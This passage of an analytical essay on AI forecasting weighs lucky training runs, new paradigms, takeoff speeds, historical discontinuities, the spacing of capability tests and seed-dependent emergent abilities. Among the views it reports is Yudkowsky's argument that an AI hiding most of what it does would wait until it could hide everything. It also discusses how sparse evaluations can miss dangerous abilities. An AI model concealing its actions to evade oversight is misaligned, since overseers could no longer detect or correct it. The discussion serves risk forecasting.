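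The rate could also change. New ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but Alexander thought that growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels this out, and that AI's own contributions would speed up progress further. If Benson-Tilsen is right that the new researchers mostly think alike, they offset less of the difficulty than the same number of independent thinkers would. On the other hand, the calculation counts only advances that people have recognised. It took several years to become clear how much the transformer mattered, and its successor may already be described in a paper that few people have read.

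A new paradigm would not necessarily lead to AGI. If one in three advances of this size would supply what is missing, a 25% chance of an advance means about an 8% chance of the right one. A new paradigm would also take time to develop, though Alexander argued that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that a laboratory could now give a new method enough compute immediately.

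That is only partly convincing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, reviews what else had to change. Until 2022, developers divided compute between parameters and data in the wrong proportions, and they found the mistake only through a series of expensive training runs. They also needed new techniques to keep models from running out of memory on long texts. Chip makers have probably adapted their designs to transformers, so a very different method might run poorly on today's hardware. Existing compute would shorten the wait, perhaps by years, but developers would have to repeat some of this work.

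Alexander also expected laboratories not to risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. He thought that if the improvement stopped, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and one would work. That prediction assumes that the right proposal already exists. His view also implies that today's large training runs are mostly not attempts at a new paradigm, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's complaint.

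### Cheaper attempts

Byrnes does expect a new paradigm. He doesn't think language models will ever become AGI, and expects it to come instead from an algorithm like that of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is probably fairly simple, because the cortex consists of many similar units and learns nearly everything during a person's life. He guessed that the new paradigm would arrive in 5 to 25 years and could reach human level with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4.

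At the 2025 price mentioned earlier, about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, such a run would cost around $13,000. Developers passed that scale years ago. If Byrnes is right, they have long had enough compute for AGI, so making the largest runs bigger can't be bringing it closer. The relevant attempts would be small experiments with unusual algorithms, and their number would depend on how many people have such an algorithm worth trying.

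One online debater saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. They pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's main algorithm, if the brain has one. The cortex shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but not how long it will take to find. If language models stopped improving, their partial success wouldn't mean that AGI was one simple insight away.

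Language models might help to find the missing algorithm, though Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools. Their success in mathematics may not carry over to this search, because a computer can check each step of a proof, while only experiments can show whether a new algorithm works. Benson-Tilsen said he would think AGI much closer if AI produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and at a similar rate.

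The best reply to Benson-Tilsen is that compute helps people test ideas even if it can't supply them. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of AI timelines, estimated that a human upbringing involves 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 30 years, or about 10²⁴ FLOP in total. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* recounts that she put the cost of this at about $10 million in 2019, and gave only 5% weight to the idea that AGI would need about that much computation. At the 2025 price, the same computation costs about $670,000.

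OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final training runs in 2024, enough to buy more than 22,000 runs of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the price of one such run falls to $30,000, as the debater who made the cheap-compute argument expected by about 2030, a small university group could afford several. Such groups can take risks that a company spending a billion dollars on one run cannot, so cheaper compute could make the attempts more varied as well as more numerous. For this reason, a commenter on the Benson-Tilsen and Demski debate expected researchers to find the missing paradigms faster in the 2030s, even if language models stopped improving.

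Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge as an example of what small budgets can do. Contestants train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, their models reached roughly the level of GPT-2. Demski took this as a sign that language models' need for huge amounts of data isn't a fundamental limit. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is so much less capable than later models.

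Still, cheap compute doesn't help someone who has no new ideas to try. The debater who made the cheap-compute argument put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if progress with language models stalled, which seems reasonable for someone who thinks the number of experiments matters. Benson-Tilsen's lower figure makes sense if a shortage of good ideas is what limits progress.

### New ideas or more compute

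Looking at where recent progress came from is one way to judge between these views. If laboratories keep finding important new ideas in their ordinary research, the next few years of research could well turn up whatever is missing. But if they have mostly been scaling up ideas they already had, their record gives little reason to expect that.

Until early 2025, most of the evidence suggested that progress came mainly from scale. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

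An earlier estimate put the gain in language-model training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the remainder came from a few changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the transformer, so developers kept gaining from one old idea as their models grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress.

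Byrnes similarly estimated that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have multiplied efficiency by less than ten in total, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that this reduction might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering improvements and 8 from better data. He stressed that he was no expert in training language models and that the split was a guess.

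But efficiency gains don't account for all progress. Demski became more confident in short timelines because labs had twice changed direction when they needed to, first with chat training in 2022 and then with reasoning models in 2024. A reader of the first version of Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that reinforcement learning on checkable answers was a real invention, which had made possible advanced mathematics, programming and tool use that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

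Reasoning models were a new method, but perhaps not a new idea on the scale Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and it began to work on long chains of reasoning only once language models had become reliable enough. *The case for AGI by 2030* lists reinforcement learning as one of four drivers of recent progress, along with larger pretraining runs, longer thinking time and software that lets models act as agents. It describes much of the work as closer to engineering than to great intellectual breakthroughs. If AGI needs only a series of advances like this one, the laboratories seem well placed to find them, because larger models keep making old ideas practical.

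Progress since early 2025 is harder to explain by scale alone, because the largest known training run has barely grown. The better methods behind it could be new ideas, or more reinforcement learning and better data within the same total compute. To find out, someone would have to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on the models of 2025 and 2026, testing one change at a time, but the companies keep most of those changes secret.

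## Whether a near miss would come first

A company can reach a transformative capability unexpectedly only if no earlier model came close to it, because a near miss would give the company and its rivals some warning. Extra training runs might raise the chance of reaching the capability by luck, but they also produce more near misses, so it isn't obvious that they make a surprise more likely.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued about this with a commenter called Ofer, below the 80th issue of Shah's Alignment Newsletter. That issue summarized interviews by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, with four people who were fairly optimistic about AI safety. Shah was one of them, and gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without further work by people who focus on the long-term future. But Shah's optimism depended on AI progressing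 gradually. If AI advanced in one large jump, Shah put the chance of doom at 70%, with much less confidence in that figure.

### A $100 million search and a $1 billion search

Ofer's scenario involves neural architecture search, in which software proposes and tests neural network designs to find better ones. In it, a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on a single search over a slightly new range of designs and finds one that becomes AGI once trained with enough compute. This could happen even if nobody had built anything close to AGI before the search began.

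Shah thought this could happen only if the successful design was fragile, meaning that even a slight change would stop it working. Otherwise, many similar designs would almost work, and researchers should have found one of them earlier. But a search that improves designs step by step could find a fragile design only by luck, because the designs around it give no sign that it is there. Ofer replied that the search could pass through designs that were almost AGI on its way. If all those steps took place inside one search, the result would still be a jump for the rest of the world.

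Shah then asked why a laboratory would go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion one without trying $10 million in between. Ofer accepted the point and supposed that a $100 million search had come just before the $1 billion one. The argument was now about whether that smaller search would have found something close to AGI.

A search with ten times the money can test up to ten times as many designs, or designs up to ten times as large. Testing ten times as many randomly chosen designs raises the chance of success at most tenfold. Shah saw nothing in the history of machine learning to suggest that a model nowhere near AGI would become AGI if it were made ten times larger.

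Ofer pointed out that successful designs might be very rare, perhaps one in ten billion, without being fragile. Shah answered that designs that are almost good enough would then be more common, perhaps one in a billion. If the $1 billion search tests ten billion designs at random, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one success. The $100 million search tests one billion designs, which gives it only a 9.5% chance of finding a success but a 63% chance of finding a near miss.

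More generally, if near misses are k times as common as successes, and researchers test designs one at a time at random, then

chance that a near miss comes first = k ÷ (k + 1)

With k = 10, that is 91%. Shah expected k to be far larger, and gave the example of a design that involves a thousand choices with ten options each. If only one design is the best, 9,000 others differ from it in a single choice. If all of those are nearly as good, the chance of finding the best design before any of them is about 1 in 9,000. But if a single wrong choice ruins the design, none of the 9,000 is a near miss. The calculation assumes that designs aren't fragile, so it can't show that near misses are common.

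Ofer's last objection was that a real search is guided. When it finds a promising design, it tries variations on that design, so a search that reaches a near miss may keep improving it until it has AGI. It would end with a near miss only if it got stuck there. Shah agreed but maintained that the $100 million search would have found the near misses.

That reply works only if the smaller search runs out of money at the right point. Suppose a guided search needs some fixed budget to reach AGI, and has a near miss once it has spent half of it. A $100 million search then ends with a near miss only if AGI takes between $100 million and $200 million. If the required budget is equally likely to be anywhere between $100 million and $1 billion on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is 30%. In general, if near misses begin at a fraction f of the required budget, and each search is r times as large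 as the last,

chance that the previous search ended in a near miss = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(r)

up to a maximum of 100%. If budgets only double from one search to the next, the previous search is sure to have ended in a near miss. So Ofer's scenario is plausible if budgets grow in large leaps and near misses cover a narrow range, but not otherwise.

### The best of n attempts

Shah also argued that extra attempts soon stop improving the best result by much. If each attempt's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the expected best of n attempts is n/(n + 1). That is about 0.990 for 100 attempts and 0.999 for 1,000.

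That conclusion depends on quality having a ceiling, and Shah acknowledged that real distributions would probably have more results near the bottom. In an exponential distribution, high values become steadily rarer, but there is no upper limit. If the average quality is 1, the expected best of n attempts is about ln(n) + 0.58, so making ten times as many attempts raises it by about 2.3. In a Pareto distribution, exceptional values are much more common. If the exponent is 2, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², and making ten times as many attempts multiplies the expected best by about 3.2.

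| Distribution of quality | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

The three distributions produce new records equally often. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth is a record with probability 1/n. The second attempt has a 50% chance of beating the first, while the hundredth has a 1% chance of beating the previous 99. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 produces about 2.3 new records on average.

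How far a new record beats the old one depends only on the upper tail of the distribution. In the uniform case, a new record closes half the remaining gap to the ceiling on average. In the exponential case, it beats the old record by one unit on average, however high the old record is, and by more than three units only 5% of the time. In the Pareto case, a new record has a 25% chance of being at least twice as good as the old one and a 1% chance of being at least ten times as good.

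The tail therefore also determines whether a near miss is likely. If a near miss is anything that falls short of AGI but is at least half as good as AGI requires, the Pareto distribution makes near misses three times as common as successes, and the first success has a 25% chance of coming before any near miss. If a near miss has to be at least 90% as good, that chance rises to 81%.

Nobody has measured the tail for AI models, but the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between the 10th and 90th percentiles gives a rough idea. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 such models would typically be about three times as efficient as the best of 100. By their formula, that would raise a benchmark score from 50% to only 59%, and even that gain assumes the whole spread is due to luck. But a sample of 809 models provides little evidence about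 results too rare to appear in it.

### Runs that build on earlier runs

A laboratory starts each training run from the methods and data that worked last time, changes some of them and often adds compute, so its next model will usually be better than its last. If the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of large runs had instead been random draws from a fixed distribution, the next one would have had a 3% chance of being the best yet. Leading developers beat the record far more often than that.

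When training runs build on each other, a near miss is likely to come before AGI if the near-miss range is wide compared with the typical gain from one model to the next. Suppose the gains follow an exponential distribution with an average of one unit. The chance that no model lands in a range w units wide is then e^(−w). Developers would have a 5% chance of skipping the near-miss range if it covers the three units below AGI, and a 37% chance if it covers only one unit.

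A near miss may be brief, because a laboratory with a model that is nearly good enough has strong reason to concentrate on improving it, as Ofer's guided search would. A new method can also produce a gain unlike any earlier one. One reader of an essay by Christiano suggested that AI researchers might be solving some crucial sub-problem with the wrong kind of algorithm, one whose computing needs grow much too fast with the size of the problem. A better algorithm might then bring a sudden jump, especially if the necessary hardware already existed. Christiano knew of no such case with a significant economic effect, and said that even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to the idea of a sudden takeoff.

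The transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a new method only matched the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its advantage then grew at the same rate. At 10²⁶ FLOP it would be about 300 times as efficient. A laboratory that tested the method only at those two sizes would be surprised, but one that also tested it at 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first see near misses, with advantages of about 7-fold and 46-fold.

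### Christiano's case for gradual progress

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) still gives the standard argument that weaker systems will come first. It relies on the claims that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If many people are trying to build such an AI, somebody should therefore build the worse version first and profit from it.

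Christiano put this in terms of investment. If a company can raise some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could radically transform the world. The investors would have made enormous profits in those six months. For nobody to have trained that earlier AI, many competing companies would have had to overlook an obvious opportunity.

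He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this slower transition would be fast by ordinary standards, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A process that steadily improves one quality can cause sudden changes in another that it does not select for. AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

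Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, as a break in the trend. Christiano attributed much of the break to spending. Individual programmers had written Go programs until DeepMind assigned a large team, and a technology is easier to improve when little has been spent on it. He expected developers of AGI to compete with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, which would leave few easy gains.

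He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. At some point, AI will make the whole field advance twice as fast. The next doubling in speed might take six months, and the one after that three months. On this view, AI will contribute about as much as human researchers before it contributes more, and it would not go from contributing almost nothing to doubling its own ability every ten seconds.

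### Yudkowsky's case against it

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system has predecessors, but he denied that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He could think of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all the same ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but the prototypes didn't fly nearly as well.

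His example of a sharp threshold was a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each neutron releases k more on average. If k is 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.001, the number keeps growing, and each starting neutron has become about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. The physicists who built the first reactor had it almost critical only about an hour before it went critical. Self-improving AI might have a similar threshold, in which case its mediocre predecessor might exist for a month or for an hour.

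Yudkowsky thought Christiano had drawn the wrong lesson from chimpanzees. He argued that evolution adds a few genes at a time, and that a few genes were enough to turn an animal that could handle a narrow range of problems into one that could eventually build nuclear plants. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he concluded, it must be possible to "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side", and AI researchers could come across a similar step.

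He also doubted that weaker AI would transform the economy, because regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep people from using it. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. Some abilities also become useful only when they are nearly perfect. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait to act until it could hide everything.

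Yudkowsky's argument supports the idea of sudden progress, but not the idea of stumbling on AGI. He expected AGI to come from a project explicitly trying to build it, because he thought it easier to build on purpose than by accident. Such a project could still misjudge how close it was to AGI.

The two also disagreed about Codex, an OpenAI programming model from 2021. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it almost useless and predicted a series of gradually less bad coding assistants, which would speed up programming significantly before AGI arrived. Coding assistants have followed that path fairly closely, since many engineers didn't find AI agents extremely useful until early 2026. This supports Christiano's view, but only for one occupation. Yudkowsky had allowed that AI might learn many skills from large datasets before anyone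 found a more general kind of intelligence, so he could accept the history of coding assistants and still expect a jump.

Neither argument rules out the other's outcome. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Whether progress looks sudden also depends on how it is measured. Shah suggested that most tasks require the same few underlying abilities at close to human level. If those abilities improve smoothly, the number of tasks at which AI beats people could still rise very suddenly. A developer would see this jump coming if it measured the underlying abilities, but not if it only counted completed tasks.

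### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appealed to history, mostly through a few favourite examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, is more systematic. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far beyond the earlier trend, and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a technology had been improving by two units a year and a new invention brought it to 800, up from 600 five years earlier, it made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

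AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to stand out from it. The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events accounted for them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser;
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it;
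- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and the second;
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic;
- the George Washington Bridge;
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War;
- nuclear weapons;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile;
- YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but AI Impacts had looked for technologies likely to have them, so it described its results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, and the average trend had about one per thousand years. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a separate estimate from a list of 50 technologies. Twelve seemed to have had big jumps, and if closer study confirmed a third of those as large and robust, the share would be 8%. Even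 that might be too high, because most candidates on AI Impacts' list did not meet its full standard.

Of 16 trends in product features, such as building height or ship size, 11 had a large discontinuity, while none of the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's performance at its main purpose had one. Six is a small number, but the pattern is what Christiano would expect, since people work hardest to improve the things they actually want. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was enormous but ran at a loss for years. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition around 2012, had a discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress.

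*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) explains that several of the large jumps came from thresholds. The speed and range of aircraft both improved gradually after 1903, but no plane could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first plane to make the crossing nonstop, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. A plane with a range of 1,500 miles was a near miss, but it didn't appear in the record of Atlantic crossings.

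Ballistic missiles are an even clearer case. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one able to cross was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace noted that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump. Yudkowsky's reactor was predictable too. Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer of material, and worked out beforehand which layer would make the reaction sustain itself.

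Nuclear weapons would have been harder to foresee. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They depended on a newly discovered physical process, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion developing them, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before. For AI, the closest parallel would be a new paradigm that a rich laboratory immediately tried at full scale.

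AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that no argument so far justifies expecting a large jump above the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, though it treats the question as open. A rate of one large jump per thousand years is about a 1% chance per decade. But a jump in AI could be dangerous without being large by this standard. If compute grows fourfold a year, a model that performed as if it had 10,000 times its actual compute would be less than seven years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted that as even a moderate discontinuity. A jump worth one or two years of recent progress might be enough to turn a useful research assistant into a system that automates research. For jumps of that size, the record of AI models is better evidence than historical cases such as pyramids and telegraph cables.

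### How far apart tests can be

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, but they can't test continuously. If they test only after compute has grown by a set amount, they are assuming that no ability will go from harmless to dangerous between tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety (Shah et al.) makes this assumption explicit as "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, the company can find problems in weaker models and correct its methods before it trains stronger ones.

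The formula for Ofer's guided search shows how closely spaced the tests must be. Suppose a developer tests its models each time effective compute has grown fourfold. If the first detectable signs of an ability appear at or before a quarter of the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous, a test will always catch them in time. If they appear at half, a test will catch them in time 50% of the time. These figures assume the tests can detect the signs, which may be difficult if a model has skills nobody thought to look for.

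DeepMind's assumption is about inputs, so it can hold even if progress is very fast in calendar time. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute grows fourfold in about seven months. If AI makes research several times faster, the same growth might take a few weeks, and a company could detect every warning sign but have little time to respond.

A single training run can also be much larger than the one before. Suppose a laboratory increases compute a hundredfold in one run and tests only the finished model. If an ability's first signs appear at a quarter of the compute it needs, the laboratory has a 30% chance of having seen those signs before the ability arrives. It can improve those odds by training models of intermediate size or by testing the large one at several points during training. But a warning during the run helps only if the laboratory is willing to stop training a model on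 which it may already have spent billions of dollars.

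## Chance inside a training run: random seeds and sudden abilities

Models of the same size and design may have different abilities, though a developer who tests models of intermediate size before training a large one assumes they have much the same ones. Every training run starts from random parameter values and takes its data in a random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. If two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different abilities, each run is a roll of the dice, as the chance reading requires.

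### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size, which they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among their examples. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abilities might only seem to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring.

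Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then q¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Score on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on each step rises evenly down the table, but the score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. On a test of a hundred questions, the models in the first two rows would probably both score zero. Someone who needs all ten steps done has good reason to care about the score, but a developer who tracked accuracy on single steps would have expected the ability to emerge.

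Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that about 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed abrupt even under smoother scoring. They also point out that researchers usually plot a single training run at each model size. Such a plot can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed.

### Two clusters of outcomes

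Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The team used 200 seeds for each model size and varied size in two series. In one, the models had six layers and ranged in width from one attention head per layer to twelve. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words or symbols it draws on at each point.) In the other, the width was fixed and the depth ranged from one layer to twelve.

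At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. Once the models had two heads or three layers, some runs suddenly did very well, and at many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As size increased further, the share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) rose gradually, and so did their average accuracy. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size.

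Training one model at each size can produce the same kind of sudden jump. Suppose 30% of seeds succeed at the smallest size, 50% at the next and 70% at the largest. One series of runs might go failure, failure, success, which would make the ability seem to appear at the third size. In another series it might seem to appear at the second. About three series in ten would include a success followed by a failure in a larger model. Zhao and colleagues also used 250 seeds to test a second task, counting upwards over sequences longer than any in training. Performance jumped suddenly in some series and improved steadily in others.

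Zhao and colleagues also scored the addition models on a continuous measure, each model's largest loss on any single symbol of the answer. The two clusters remained, so they are not a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so a more realistic test started with two finished models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Their last attention layer and output layer were reset to random values, using 80 seeds for each data mixture, and training continued on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or better. The larger model reached that point with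 only 10% MMLU data.

That experiment is less dramatic than it sounds, because the runs shared nearly all of their original training and the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. But it shows that a developer can make success more likely by supplying more relevant data, without rerunning anything.

Larger models did not always depend less on luck. In a third task, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that each fitted two different rules, and were then tested to see which rule they had adopted. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they had learned neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

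In these experiments, success depended on both model size and chance. One-layer models never managed the longer counting sequences, whatever their width or seed, so more runs would not have helped. Above the minimum size needed for success, a second run could succeed where the first had failed, so a single failure doesn't prove that a model is too small. Zhao and colleagues argue that this minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. If so, a small model could, by chance, gain an ability that forecasters expect only from a much larger one.

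The results also qualify the finding Lourie and colleagues rely on, that models with equal loss on the same data have equal abilities. Across 80 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of training loss had one smooth peak, while losses on MMLU fell into irregular clusters. Equal loss may still predict equal abilities on most tests, but it seems a poor guide to a skill that models of that size can only just learn.

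### A skill that arrives at a random step

*Random Scaling* did not explain what happens inside a model when it acquires such a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by studying Pythia, an open family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout its 143,000 training steps, so researchers can tell roughly when each run acquired a skill.

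In one test, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then repeated them up to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, the models trained from all ten seeds learned to do this, but at smaller sizes some never did. Successful runs learned it at widely different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

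The model's performance jumped when certain attention heads learned which positions to attend to. To repeat a sequence, one head has to attend to the previous symbol and another to the place where that symbol appeared before. To test whether these attention patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model saved just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the patterns from the copy saved just after. This change alone gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's performance.

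They then built an artificial task in which they knew the right attention pattern. The model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on a fixed selection of the first 16. When each new bit depended on eight of the original bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they nudged its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. Almost all the difficulty was in finding the pattern, and models trained with different seeds learned its parts in different orders and at different times.

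Models with more heads did better on this task, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately. A single run of a large model would then include many attempts, which would explain why larger models succeed more reliably. It would also mean that training for longer can often substitute for trying another seed, because a run that hasn't yet found the pattern may still do so later. However, their Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

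### What extra runs are worth

If 20% of seeds lead to a skill at a given model size, the chance that at least one of three independent runs produces it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. At other sizes, doing three runs instead of one may barely change the chance.

| Share of seeds that acquire the skill | One run | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (below the minimum size) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
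| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

Two laboratories' methods may be highly correlated, but random seeds are independent, so the formula for repeated trials applies exactly if the share of seeds that produce the ability is known. Usually it isn't, and this uncertainty makes extra runs add less to the chance of getting the ability.

The value of extra runs also depends on the width of the range of sizes in which some seeds succeed and others fail. If the share of seeds that succeed rises from 5% to 95% as compute doubles, a developer that increases compute tenfold from one model to the next will usually skip the range. The best measurement of such a range comes from reinforcement learning.

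### Reinforcement learning

Luck can affect reinforcement learning because a model can only be rewarded for something it happens to try. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models that played a text puzzle. A key opens a locked chest four times out of five, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers pretrained the models on scripted games, so they could control how often a model had seen a player switch tools.

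During reinforcement learning, the model made a group of attempts at each problem, and training compared the attempts within each group. If every attempt failed, the group had no effect on training. Training could reinforce switching only through groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Before training began, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of such groups per run, and this number predicted the results of 400 runs well. One run in ten learned to switch when the expected number was about 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was about 80.

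Few runs learned the skill only partly. In one set of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch on any of nine test problems, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 learned to switch on some of them. Of two runs with the same settings, one could learn the skill and the other fail to.

The same experiments also show that more rolls can be worse than one, which weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for the dice metaphor. Splitting a fixed training budget into shorter runs, each restarted from the original model and so losing the previous run's progress, reduced the number of successes. Nine of ten seeds succeeded with one long run, seven with two shorter runs, five with four and three with eight.

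A single run that uses the whole budget has 80 expected groups and a 90% chance of success. Splitting that budget into eight runs with 10 expected groups each gives each run a 10% chance and lowers the chance that at least one succeeds to 57%. Reaching 90% with runs of that size would take 22 of them, at nearly three times the cost of the single run.

In this puzzle, 22 lucky or unlucky runs are worth about as much as one run eight times as long. In the ten-order example, a factor of eight is 0.9 orders of magnitude and would add about 9 percentage points to the chance of success. That is more than the 3 points from assuming luck was worth a factor of two, but still small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute AGI needs. The factor of eight also comes from a single artificial skill in models of at most 85 million parameters. The required number of groups changed with the training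 settings, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues do not expect 35 to hold elsewhere.

They also found that a skill can seem impossible to learn when the training budget is too small. When only one of 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining data showed the switch, no run learned it at the original budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four to eight times as much. On this evidence, a developer whose run has failed should usually continue it instead of starting again.

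The same split appeared outside language models. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, trained a program to solve equations one step at a time and found that, at ten times the original scale, the program either learned the task or got stuck in a bad strategy, depending on the seed.

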